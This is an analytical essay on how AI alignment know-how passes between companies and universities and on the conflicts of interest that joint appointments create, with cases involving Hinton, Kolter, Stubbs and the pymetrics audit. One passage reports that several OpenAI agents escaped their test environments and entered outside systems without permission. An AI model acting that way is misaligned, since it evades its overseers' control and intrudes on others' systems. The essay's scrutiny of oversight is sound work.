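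Location is another sign that some of the knowledge is tacit. California and Massachusetts had 14% of the American population but 49% of the country's biotechnology products in development, which Zucker and colleagues attribute to know-how staying near the people who had it. MATS brings most of its fellows to Berkeley and London and pays for their housing, which suggests that reading papers isn't enough. But it also lets some exceptional fellows take part remotely, so working side by side may be less essential than it was in biotechnology labs.

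Companies choose to keep other knowledge private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user conversation logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Companies also deny outsiders access to unreleased models. Little of this is tacit, since a company could release the files at any time and outsiders could study them. The mechanism from biotechnology therefore does not apply, because the barrier is company policy rather than the difficulty of learning.

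A professor with a company post may see this material but can pass on only what the contract allows. Some of what the professor can't share can still influence work at the university. Suppose the professor learns at the company that a popular safety test stops working on the next generation of models. The professor may have to keep that secret but can steer students away from spending two years improving the test. The students benefit, but they learn little about why the test fails, and other scientists cannot check whether the professor is right.

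### How the routes compare

No public register lists joint appointments in alignment, and several other routes are just as hard to count. The speeds and depths in the table are rough judgments.

| Route | Speed | Depth | Main direction | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment or leave | Slow to arrange, then continuous | High for the professor, lower for students | Both ways | Probably dozens of professors in alignment |
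| Publication | Fast once the company approves | Low for tacit skills | Outward, to everyone | Thousands of safety papers |
| Hiring graduates | Several years of training | High | University to company | 70.7% of new AI doctorates in 2022, in all areas of AI |
| Fellowships | Two to four months | Medium | Into companies and safety groups | More than 500 people through MATS and 200 through Anthropic |
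| Moves between companies | Fast | High | Company to company | No reliable count |
| Company grants and model access | Months | Low to medium | Company to outsiders, with results coming back | Grants in the millions of dollars |
| Government institutes | Fast, when they test before a release | Medium to high | Company to government, then partly to the public | Models from several companies |

The best figures are for the fellowships. MATS has trained more than 500 researchers, who have coauthored over 200 papers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly on AI safety or security, and 10% have cofounded active start-ups in the field. In an earlier notice, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at the large AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute, and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

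These figures have the same weakness as the comparison between firms with and without stars. MATS accepted about one in 18 applicants for its summer 2026 program, so its fellows were probably able and committed before they arrived, and many might have entered the field anyway. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the survey probably overstates the program's benefits. Even so, the answers suggest that a fellowship works partly by making people more credible to others, much as a Nobel laureate's name could reassure a biotechnology firm's investors.

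Anthropic planned the pilot of its own fellowship program for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time. If that rate held for all 200, about 70 would join, which is probably more than the total number of professors with joint posts in alignment.

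Fellows learn from company researchers but may not see much that is secret. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice to its graduate students, explains that fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. But their mentors propose the projects, and a mentor who works with unreleased models knows which questions are likely to matter next year. Secret knowledge can therefore affect a fellow's work indirectly, as it does the work of students whose professor has a company post.

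Scholars in philosophy, law, economics and related fields can get closer access through Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which offers four months with the company's frontier models and internal evaluation tools and pays $100,000 to $167,000 for that period. Anthropic's residents also work with frontier models. A professor could take a six-week residency over a summer and return to campus without a joint appointment, although Anthropic designed the residency for people who want to move into AI research full time.

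A researcher who changes companies brings more tacit knowledge than any visitor could acquire. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and continued his alignment research there. He could not take OpenAI's data, but he knew which approaches had given disappointing results. Such a move helps the new employer immediately but may do nothing for universities.

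Grants and model access reach people who never join a company's staff. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning very capable systems, much of it open to universities. A grant can pay for students and computers, but recipients don't learn from it how a company trains its models. Outsiders can test a model's answers through a public interface, though Strauss and colleagues warn that this kind of access often hides the internal workings that matter for safety. They add that universities' partnerships with companies usually limit access tightly, and that the company has to approve publication. A professor with a joint appointment often faces a similar review.

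Government institutes can see closed models without working for the companies that make them. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests models from competing companies, sometimes before release. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike a professor who sees how one company works, an institute can compare several and notice a problem they share. Institute staff still depend on the companies for access, and they can publish only part of what they find. The UK institute also pays for outside research through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with a £15 million fund.

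### Who writes alignment papers, and with whom

If joint appointments were the main route for alignment knowledge, papers by people with two affiliations should be common in alignment research and should connect groups that otherwise rarely work together. Existing studies come close to testing this, but none distinguishes papers by a professor who lists two employers from papers that a professor and a company researcher write together.

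Strauss and colleagues studied 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 795 came from six American universities and 383 from five companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities did.

The study gives each author a single affiliation, so a professor with two employers counts as belonging to only one. The sample also leaves out most of the universities whose professors have done well-known alignment work inside companies. It includes Bowman's NYU but not Toronto, Harvard or Texas. OpenAlex, the public index the researchers used, contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the largest alignment groups, so they collected those from the company's website.

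*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the coauthors of 6,442 papers at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. It sorted the papers into AI safety, which includes most alignment research, and AI ethics, which is more concerned with bias and present harms. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that share rose to about 91% when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

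A few people can evidently connect two research communities, as professors with joint appointments might connect universities and companies. But Roytburg and Miller did not examine where researchers work, and many of the people who link safety with ethics may work only at universities. They also excluded preprints, which many company researchers use to publish their alignment work.

Maganur and Kejriwal sorted authors by employer, but for AI research in general, not just alignment. Of the 28,370 preprints from 2025 that they could classify, 7,441 (26%) were mixed, meaning they listed both a university and a company as affiliations. They also checked 50 of the 16,462 unclassified papers by hand and found that 30% were mixed. Applying that rate to all the unclassified papers gives about 28% overall. A paper counts as mixed whether one professor lists both employers or two people list one each,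 so joint appointments could account for nearly all of the 28% or very little of it.

Much of this collaboration is also on topics far from alignment. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of leading AI conferences, found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had the most joint papers. Google and Meta published many papers with universities, but neither appears in the study's map of pairs of institutions with more than five joint papers. Their joint papers may be spread thinly over many universities, whereas a few prolific professors with joint appointments would produce many papers with the same few universities.

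Someone could separate the two kinds of mixed paper by checking author affiliations. To count fairly, they would choose a rule for selecting papers before looking at any authors, such as taking the newest papers on a public list that test or train a language model for alignment. They would then sort the papers into those where at least one person lists both a university and a company, those where the two appear only under different people, and those that lack one or the other.

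Ten papers would be too few for a reliable estimate. If two of the ten had an author with both affiliations, the true share could be from about 3% to 56%. With 200 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 18% to 23%. Even a large count would include doctoral students on company internships and people who had just changed jobs. It would miss professors on leave who list only the company, and anything a professor taught without writing a paper.

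### Why universities may depend on joint appointments

Most other ways of passing on tacit knowledge move people into companies. Graduates and many fellows take jobs there, and Anthropic's residency is for senior people who want to leave their field for AI. Universities can learn how companies train and test their models only if someone comes back to teach it, and professors with joint appointments or on leave are among the few who do. Boaz Barak's Harvard course on AI safety is one example.

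Such professors are few, but they teach people for years. If 20 professors with joint posts each supervised seven doctoral students in alignment, the students would receive a total of 140 years of training each year. If MATS trains 360 people a year for ten weeks each, its fellows receive a total of about 69 years. Joint appointments would then provide about twice as much training time, although with five-year doctorates the professors would take on only about 28 new students a year.

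That comparison overstates the professors' contribution. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a fellow probably gets much more attention each week than a doctoral student whose adviser spends half the week at a company. Some of the doctoral students would also work on subjects where the company's know-how doesn't help. But a student who spends five years with a good adviser can attempt problems too large to finish in ten weeks, and may learn how to choose what to work on next.

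### Why the field as a whole probably does not

Fellows using open models and public interfaces have published influential alignment work, which would be unlikely if most important knowledge spread through professors with joint posts. Independent groups have also done leading work without being organized around such a professor. MATS alumni cofounded Apollo Research, for example, which tests AI models for deception. In biotechnology, by contrast, firms without ties to stars or other leading professors generally did worse.

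Other routes rival joint appointments, even for tacit knowledge. Someone who worked at a company full time for several years usually knows more than a professor who was there two days a week. Joe Benton took such experience from Anthropic to METR. An open tool can reach even more people. Anthropic says that its fellows' software for tracing a model's internal steps lets outside researchers run their own experiments on supported models. They may use it badly at first, but they can learn from one another without hiring its inventors.

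Professors with joint appointments are least free to share the proprietary knowledge that universities lack most. If they cannot discuss unreleased models on campus, more joint appointments will do little to give universities access to that knowledge, whereas a change in a company's publication or access policy could help every university at once.

Joint appointments are therefore unlikely to be the main route for alignment knowledge overall. Papers and code spread written knowledge faster, and full-time researchers who change jobs probably carry more of the tacit knowledge. The case for joint appointments is stronger for tacit knowledge going from companies back to universities, because so few people return by other routes. But even that case rests on a handful of professors and an estimate of training time rather than a measured effect.

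### What data would decide it

The most useful data would show when professors' students start using a company's methods. If joint appointments pass on tacit knowledge, students whose adviser joins a company should adopt its methods sooner than students of similar professors who hold only a university post. They should also adopt them before the company publishes them, since afterward anyone could learn them by reading. A second test would be possible if several company posts ended suddenly, for example because a laboratory closed. The students' advantage should then fade as the methods change.

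Companies could measure how alignment knowledge reaches them by recording where the safety methods in each released model came from. The records would distinguish methods that came from a university paper, a new employee, a fellow or a part-time professor, although a method that several people developed together would be hard to credit to one source.

Researchers could test the effect of the fellowships sooner than that of joint appointments. In the summer 2026 program, MATS mentors ranked their applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. People just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so comparing their later work would show how much the fellowship added. Researchers can't make the same comparison for joint appointments because companies do not disclose which professors they nearly hired.

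## Conflicts of interest and the rules meant to contain them

A professor who works at an AI company has a conflict of interest when judging its models, because they may lose money or a job if their judgment is harsh. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning medical trials, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment. Professors can therefore have a conflict without doing anything wrong. Nonfinancial interests, such as friendship with colleagues or the hope of a later job, can have the same effect.

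Shares create the strongest financial interest, because their value can grow much faster than a salary. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. A professor who held $200,000 of its shares throughout would have gained almost $400,000 in six months, or somewhat less after accounting for any new shares the company issued. Few professors earn that much in a year. If a new law delayed the company's next model, a professor with shares could lose more than a year's university pay, while a consultant on a fixed fee would lose little. Leaving the company doesn't end the conflict unless the professor also sells the shares, which can be difficult when the company is private.

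### Which questions professors ask

A post at a company can draw a professor toward the company's problems, as Yue's comparison of topics suggests. A company can also change what a field studies without changing any professor's mind. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose five professors study how a social network's design spreads false stories and five others study why users believe them. If the company funds only the second group, those five will publish more, win promotion and train more students. Ten years later, most of the field may be studying users, although everyone involved was honest. Coca-Cola similarly funded real science on how inactivity contributes to obesity, which drew attention away from sugar.

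Such funding is common in computer science. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked whether professors in four leading computer science departments (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Many professors' websites gave too little information to tell, so the last two columns of the table show the results assuming first that none of these professors had company funding, and then that all of them did.

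| Professors | Funded by a large technology company, where known | If none of the unknowns were | If all of the unknowns were |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 professors who wrote about ethics and whose history they could establish had some financial tie. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than other AI professors to have company grants, so the figures do not show that companies singled out their critics. The data also come from four rich departments and stop in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

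The study measured professors' ties to companies but did not test whether those with company money reached different conclusions from those without it. Abdalla and Abdalla say that most of the professors are probably well-intentioned. But they point out that Google itself has treated funding as a reason for doubt, when it questioned a campaign group's criticism of the company because Oracle, a rival, was paying for the group's work.

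### How studies are designed and reported

The best evidence that company money affects findings comes from medicine, where researchers can compare hundreds of trials that ask similar questions. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

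Part of this gap could be innocent, because a company may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. That is harder to argue about Cochrane's finding that conclusions in sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the study's own results, since a promising drug should improve both the results and the conclusions.

The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies randomly assigned patients and followed them up about as carefully as other studies did, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). A company can run a trial well and still favor its product, for example by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug.

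Industry authorship also seems to be linked to favorable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-funded trials. The results favored the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with at least one industry author and in 78.8% of those without one. A professor with a joint appointment would count as an industry author here. But this difference too may be partly a selection effect, because companies may keep their own staff closest to the trials they expect to succeed.

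Reviews of other people's research leave more room for judgment. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 whose authors had ties to the food industry, 18 had conclusions favorable to the drinks, compared with one of the nine without such ties. Only four of the 22 had clearly favorable results, so most of the difference came from how the authors interpreted their results. An AI professor who summarizes the evidence on a model's safety makes the same kind of judgment.

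Companies seem to do better on at least one measure of bias, outcome switching, in which researchers change what a trial was meant to measure after seeing how it is going. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found that the odds of switching were 73% lower in company-funded cancer trials than in nonprofit ones. Drug regulators inspect company trials closely, which may be part of the reason. If so, outside rules can limit some kinds of bias even when companies still fund the research.

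Evidence from technology companies is much less systematic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize Meta for using different statistical standards for good and bad news. In one study of whether Facebook improved well-being, company researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. When Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 election, they used the usual 5% limit and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 10% limit.

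Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the election study was arguably right and the well-being study too lenient. A few examples chosen by critics also cannot show how often this happens. Most of the paper's examples concern social media, where researchers have studied harms for longer than in AI.

Nobody appears to have compared AI studies with and without company funding, as Cochrane did for drug studies. That would require many studies of both kinds that asked the same question about the same model. Researchers seldom test a model the same way twice, and a newer model usually replaces it within months. The claim that company ties bias AI safety research is therefore mostly an inference from medicine. The inference is reasonable because the incentives are similar and AI has fewer safeguards, but nobody knows how large the bias is.

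### The dispute over the pymetrics audit

Pymetrics was a start-up whose software screened job applicants by having them play short games and comparing their play with that of a client's best employees. In 2020 it paid Northeastern University to have Christo Wilson, a computer scientist there, and his team check whether the software was fair. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the software did what the company said and applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. If 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should.

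The team took several steps to protect its independence. Pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, paid in full before it saw any findings, and did not know what tests the team would run. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson published the contract, the budget, and an agreement that he would not work for a competitor on his web page, *Algorithm Audits*. The audit also found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the bias check, so the company relied on a second employee to review each model.

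Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, were not satisfied. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the company later advertised its product as independently audited. Wilson also sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper. The reviewers did not see the authors' names and may not have known that the company had paid for the audit. Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have appeared if the audit had contradicted the company's claims.

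Their strongest objection is that the auditors agreed to a contract that ruled out questioning the four-fifths rule itself or checking combinations of groups, because the guideline does not require it. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply, and 35% of the Black women pass compared with 50% of everyone else. Women as a whole then pass 85% as often as men, and Black applicants 85% as often as white ones, so the software meets the rule. But Black women pass only 70% as often as the other three groups, a gap the audit would not have looked for.

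Wilson and colleagues defend accepting payment for the audit. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, researchers without other income could not do them, and graduate students would have to work unpaid. They also needed the company's permission to see its source code. Their precautions addressed the concern that payment would change the results, but could not address the objection about scope, because the company had to agree to the questions before the audit began. A professor who tests an AI company's models from inside the company faces the same limit on scope, usually without a public contract that shows what the limit is.

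### Results that stay inside the company

A professor can report every result in a paper honestly and still mislead readers if the company holds back other results. Suppose a company tries 20 safety training methods, none of which works. At the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work by luck. If the company lets its researchers publish only that one, outsiders will see a successful method and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

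The public has learned what companies withhold mostly through leaks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe internal research at Meta on teenagers who felt bad about their bodies. Material close to eating disorder content made up 10.5% of what these teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for others. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, Meta gives outside researchers data on teenage users, but the researchers may not ask what content those users saw. They could follow every rule of good practice and still be unable to find the effect that Meta's staff found. Four Meta employees have told Congress that the company deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta says any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy.

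AI companies have had similar disputes. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper that criticized large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research. Professors with joint appointments at Google would have gone through the same company review of their papers, though neither example involves one.

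Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold findings. A company that finds a reliable way to make AI models help with weapons, for example, should not publish the instructions. This makes the problem harder in AI than in medicine, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company withheld something to protect the public or its product.

### Students, peer review and hiring

An adviser who owns shares in a company has a personal reason to propose projects that suit it, and students find it hard to refuse them. The student may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement that delays the thesis. A 2009 report on conflicts of interest in medicine by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, lists insulating students from such conflicts among its remedies. There are no good figures on how often AI students are harmed in these ways.

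Reviewers and editors decide which papers appear, and in a small field many of them have worked for the companies whose models the papers discuss. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several cases in which academics edited or reviewed research relevant to a company that had given them substantial funding. They suspect that most of these academics saw no conflict. A reviewer with shares in OpenAI might honestly believe that a paper criticizing the company's latest model is weak, and neither the editor nor the author would know about the shares.

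A professor who also works for a company can face similar conflicts in hiring. On a university hiring committee, the professor may favor candidates who work on the company's subjects. The professor may also recommend the department's best graduates to the company before the department can make them an offer. There is even less evidence on these conflicts than on those in peer review, because hiring decisions and recommendations are both confidential.

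### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, who had divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for much of the previous decade, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly about the dangers of AI. He told MIT Technology Review that he could not discuss those dangers freely while Google paid him, because he would have to consider the effect on its business. He also wrote on Twitter that he had not left to criticize Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

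Google does not seem to have told Hinton to keep quiet. He held back out of consideration for an employer he liked, which no disclosure form or contract clause would have revealed. His post at Toronto did not solve the problem, although academic posts exist partly to protect people who say unwelcome things. Hinton was 75 and had sold a start-up to Google in 2013, so he could afford to leave. A professor in mid-career with unsold shares would give up much more by leaving. Nobody can count the warnings such people decide not to give, so this may be the least visible way a company tie affects what the public hears.

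### Zico Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, has the power to act on such concerns. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, says that his committee has the final say on releasing new models, including the Astra model OpenAI had deployed the week before. Several of OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped their test environments and entered outside systems without the researchers' permission. Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents, and OpenAI did not answer journalists' questions about his views.

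Outsiders cannot tell whether Kolter was silent because the committee was dealing with the incidents privately, as boards usually do, or because it had little to say. In 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Unlike Hinton's silence at Google, which was a side effect of his job, Kolter's discretion is part of his role, since OpenAI's staff would hardly give him frank information if he repeated it in public.

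Like a professor on leave, Kolter has a university job to fall back on if he refuses a release, but his reputation may reassure the public even if the committee is ineffective. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board and the committee that September, tried to keep his own reputation from having this effect. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by behavior it can verify from outside. By that standard, a committee that keeps its decisions secret deserves little credit in advance, however good its members are.

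### Christopher Stubbs and Anthropic's trust

On October 21, 2026, Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks of AI. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that Stubbs was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped the faculty get access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude.

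This does not show that Stubbs favored Anthropic. Claude is a leading model, and Harvard also arranged access to other companies' models. Anthropic set up the trust so that the trust's members have no financial stake in the company, which removes the largest conflict. Stubbs said he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term.

The timing still matters, because a person who hopes to join a company may favor it beforehand. If Anthropic approached Stubbs while he was advising Harvard, he should have recused himself from decisions about its products from then on. The Harvard Crimson gives no date for the first approach, and Stubbs declined to comment. When he stepped down, Harvard said he would stay on the faculty's committee on generative AI. He now has a reason to recuse himself whenever that committee discusses Claude or a competing product.

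His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who sits on Harvard's highest governing body, was on the same trust until August and then joined Anthropic's staff. Each appointment is easy to defend because a university wants advice from people who know the technology. But together they leave Harvard with several senior people who have ties to one of its suppliers and, as far as the public record shows, few without such ties who could evaluate it.

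Advice to governments raises the same concern on a larger scale. Young and colleagues note that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited an MIT laboratory's research to Congress as independent evidence while Twitter was working closely with that laboratory. The evidence from medicine is less clear on advice than on trials. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports a 2020 review which found that guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a treatment when there were conflicts of interest. But the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.93 to 1.69, so the conflicts may have had no effect.

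### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but it often fails because people do not disclose their conflicts. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 53% of the 254 people who wrote 45 medical guidelines had conflicts, yet only one guideline included a statement about them. In technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's website listed more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, but only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged its money. These numbers do not give a rate of nondisclosure, because one person may write several papers or none. Some papers that did mention company funding also declared no competing interests.

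Experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire even when people comply. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they raised their suggestions by about $4 on average, perhaps because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Disclosure also led estimators to discount the advice more, but by less than $3, so their estimates were less accurate than those of people who had heard nothing about the conflict.

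Disclosure can also make readers distrust good research. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and listed funding. The physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Company funding lowered their opinion of excellent trials about as much as of poor ones. This suspicion may be sensible on average, but it gives companies little reason to pay for better research.

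Disclosing conflicts of interest seems to have had no effect on peer reviewers. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some reviewers saw the authors' full conflict statements and others did not. The two groups gave papers almost the same ratings. Reviewers either thought the conflicts were unimportant or didn't know how to allow for them.

The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better as a deterrent than as a warning to readers. A professor will not give up an existing joint appointment because of having to disclose it in a paper, but might decline shares or a paid trip that would look bad in the disclosure. None of these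 experiments involved AI researchers.

### The philosophers' letter and the reply

In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, began circulating an open letter asking philosophy journals to require conflict of interest disclosures. O'Connor is also one of the critics of Meta's research. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes her saying that ties between industry and philosophy had grown a great deal in the previous five years. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender argue that philosophy has almost no disclosure rules because companies used to have little interest in the field. About 170 people had signed the letter by the time that article appeared.

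Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reprints the details of a letter asking journals to make authors disclose both financial and non-financial ties. Financial ties include jobs, consulting, grants and investments. Non-financial ties include unpaid advice, past positions, special access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Under this rule, a professor who tested an unreleased model without pay would have to disclose it. This makes sense because the company could withdraw access after a critical paper.

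Some philosophers who work with the industry supported disclosure but worried about its consequences. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to a note at the end of an article but asked whether journals might later refuse such work. Callender replied that he and O'Connor wanted transparency, not separation, though he favored separation in special cases such as tobacco. As a middle course, he mentioned that the University of California can accept tobacco money, but doing so triggers a special review. Patrick Lin signed the letter but warned that listing every paid conference trip would burden people for little benefit.

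Victor Kumar, another philosopher, published the fullest reply in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). He accepts that journals should require disclosure, and admits that his own favorable view of AI suits the companies, though he has taken none of their money. But he argues that professors have stronger biases against AI. Philosophers build careers by finding ethical problems, so an article criticizing AI is easier to publish than one praising it. AI has also made teaching harder and threatens the status of people who think and write for a living. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, the dominant funder of the humanities, steers research toward social justice, and that few colleagues treat its grants as a conflict of interest. He thinks a few industry-funded authors make the literature more balanced.

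Callender answered that a few funded researchers can have great influence outside universities. Most research on smoking and cancer had public or nonprofit funding, but the tobacco industry still delayed regulation by promoting a few doubters. This weakens Kumar's claim that a minority cannot do much harm, although the comparison assumes that AI companies will use their researchers as tobacco companies did.

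Kumar is probably right that professional incentives push many philosophers toward criticism, but that is a poor reason to think company ties are unimportant. Readers already know about biases that most of a field shares and can allow for them without a disclosure form, but they cannot guess which authors own shares. Opposite biases also do not reliably cancel out, because each group may neglect different questions. His argument supports disclosing foundation grants on the same terms as company money, which he says the letter also calls for.

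### Recusal, limits on shares and separate supervision

Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict. It suits discrete decisions, such as reviewing one paper or choosing which chatbot a university buys. It works badly when the conflict covers most of a person's job. A professor employed by OpenAI could avoid reviewing papers about OpenAI's models, but reviewing papers about Anthropic's models would also be a conflict, since OpenAI may benefit from a rival's failure. In a small field, an editor who excluded everyone with a tie to any leading company might run out of expert reviewers.

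Rules on recusal also need someone to enforce them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* studied 41 medical organizations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed industry payments. These 25 may have found too few experts without conflicts, or may not have checked.

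Limits on shares deal directly with the largest financial incentive. Researchers with US federal health funding must tell their university about financial interests related to their work. They must report any shares in a private company, and payments and public shares from a single company if these total more than $5,000. The university can then require them to sell the shares or give up the project. Much AI research falls outside these rules because it has other funding. Shares in a private company are also harder to sell, because the company may allow sales only at certain times. In a blind trust, a trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what they are. This achieves little if the professor knows that the trust began with one company's shares and that the trustee cannot sell them.

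A company could instead pay a visiting professor entirely in cash. The professor would still feel the ordinary pressure not to offend an employer, but would not stand to become rich if a safety problem stayed hidden. The professor would probably ask for a higher salary, and a company that wants independent advice should be willing to pay it. Universities could make cash-only pay a condition of joint appointments in safety research, where the conflict is most serious.

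Separating students from the company is less burdensome. One way is to require a second adviser, as the University of Washington does. A university could also forbid professors to supervise both the thesis and the company job of the same student. That ban would deprive some students of a good opportunity, since their adviser's company may be the best place to do the work. Allowing exceptions approved by someone outside the project would keep that option open.

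Young and colleagues want computer scientists to build a shared public register of funding, so that readers would not have to rely on authors remembering to disclose it in each paper. A 2010 law in the United States created a similar system for medicine by requiring companies to report their payments to doctors, so a payment is less likely to be missed because the recipient forgot it. A register for AI would cost little and would provide the missing figures on how many professors have company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose that journals require independent ethical review, and perhaps advance registration, for company studies involving people. Registration would let readers see how many studies a company had started but never published.

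### Bans

Some critics think these rules are not enough. Abdalla and Abdalla favor what the bioethicist Daniel Goldberg calls sequestration, ending or severely cutting back relationships between companies and professionals. They think disclosure shows that a problem exists but does not solve it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose complete separation because working with companies gives academics data they could not get otherwise and helps them turn ideas into products. In alignment research, complete separation would also have prevented Grosse's work on influence functions and would leave the testing of unreleased models to company staff and government institutes.

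The University of Florida's *Outside Research Restrictions* (2025) requires employees to do all their research as part of their university jobs. They may not put research time into an outside project or publish under another institution's name, even alongside the university's. The rule keeps research subject to the university's safeguards, such as ethical review and its claim to inventions. It also prevents a professor from being a full-time academic on paper while doing most of their work for a company.

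At Florida, part-time employees can hold a research post elsewhere if they disclose it and the dean and the vice president for research agree in writing to the division of roles. A full-time professor who wants to do research at an AI company has to go part-time, arrange a leave or resign. This will usefully prompt some professors to choose between the two jobs, but others will move to a university with looser rules and no longer teach Florida's students.

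Florida's ban covers research, not financial ties. A company can still sponsor a professor's work on campus, and a full-time professor with a start-up may advise it and guide its research after disclosing the tie. These professors often own large stakes in their start-ups, so Florida allows some arrangements that could make a professor rich while forbidding others that would pay only a salary.
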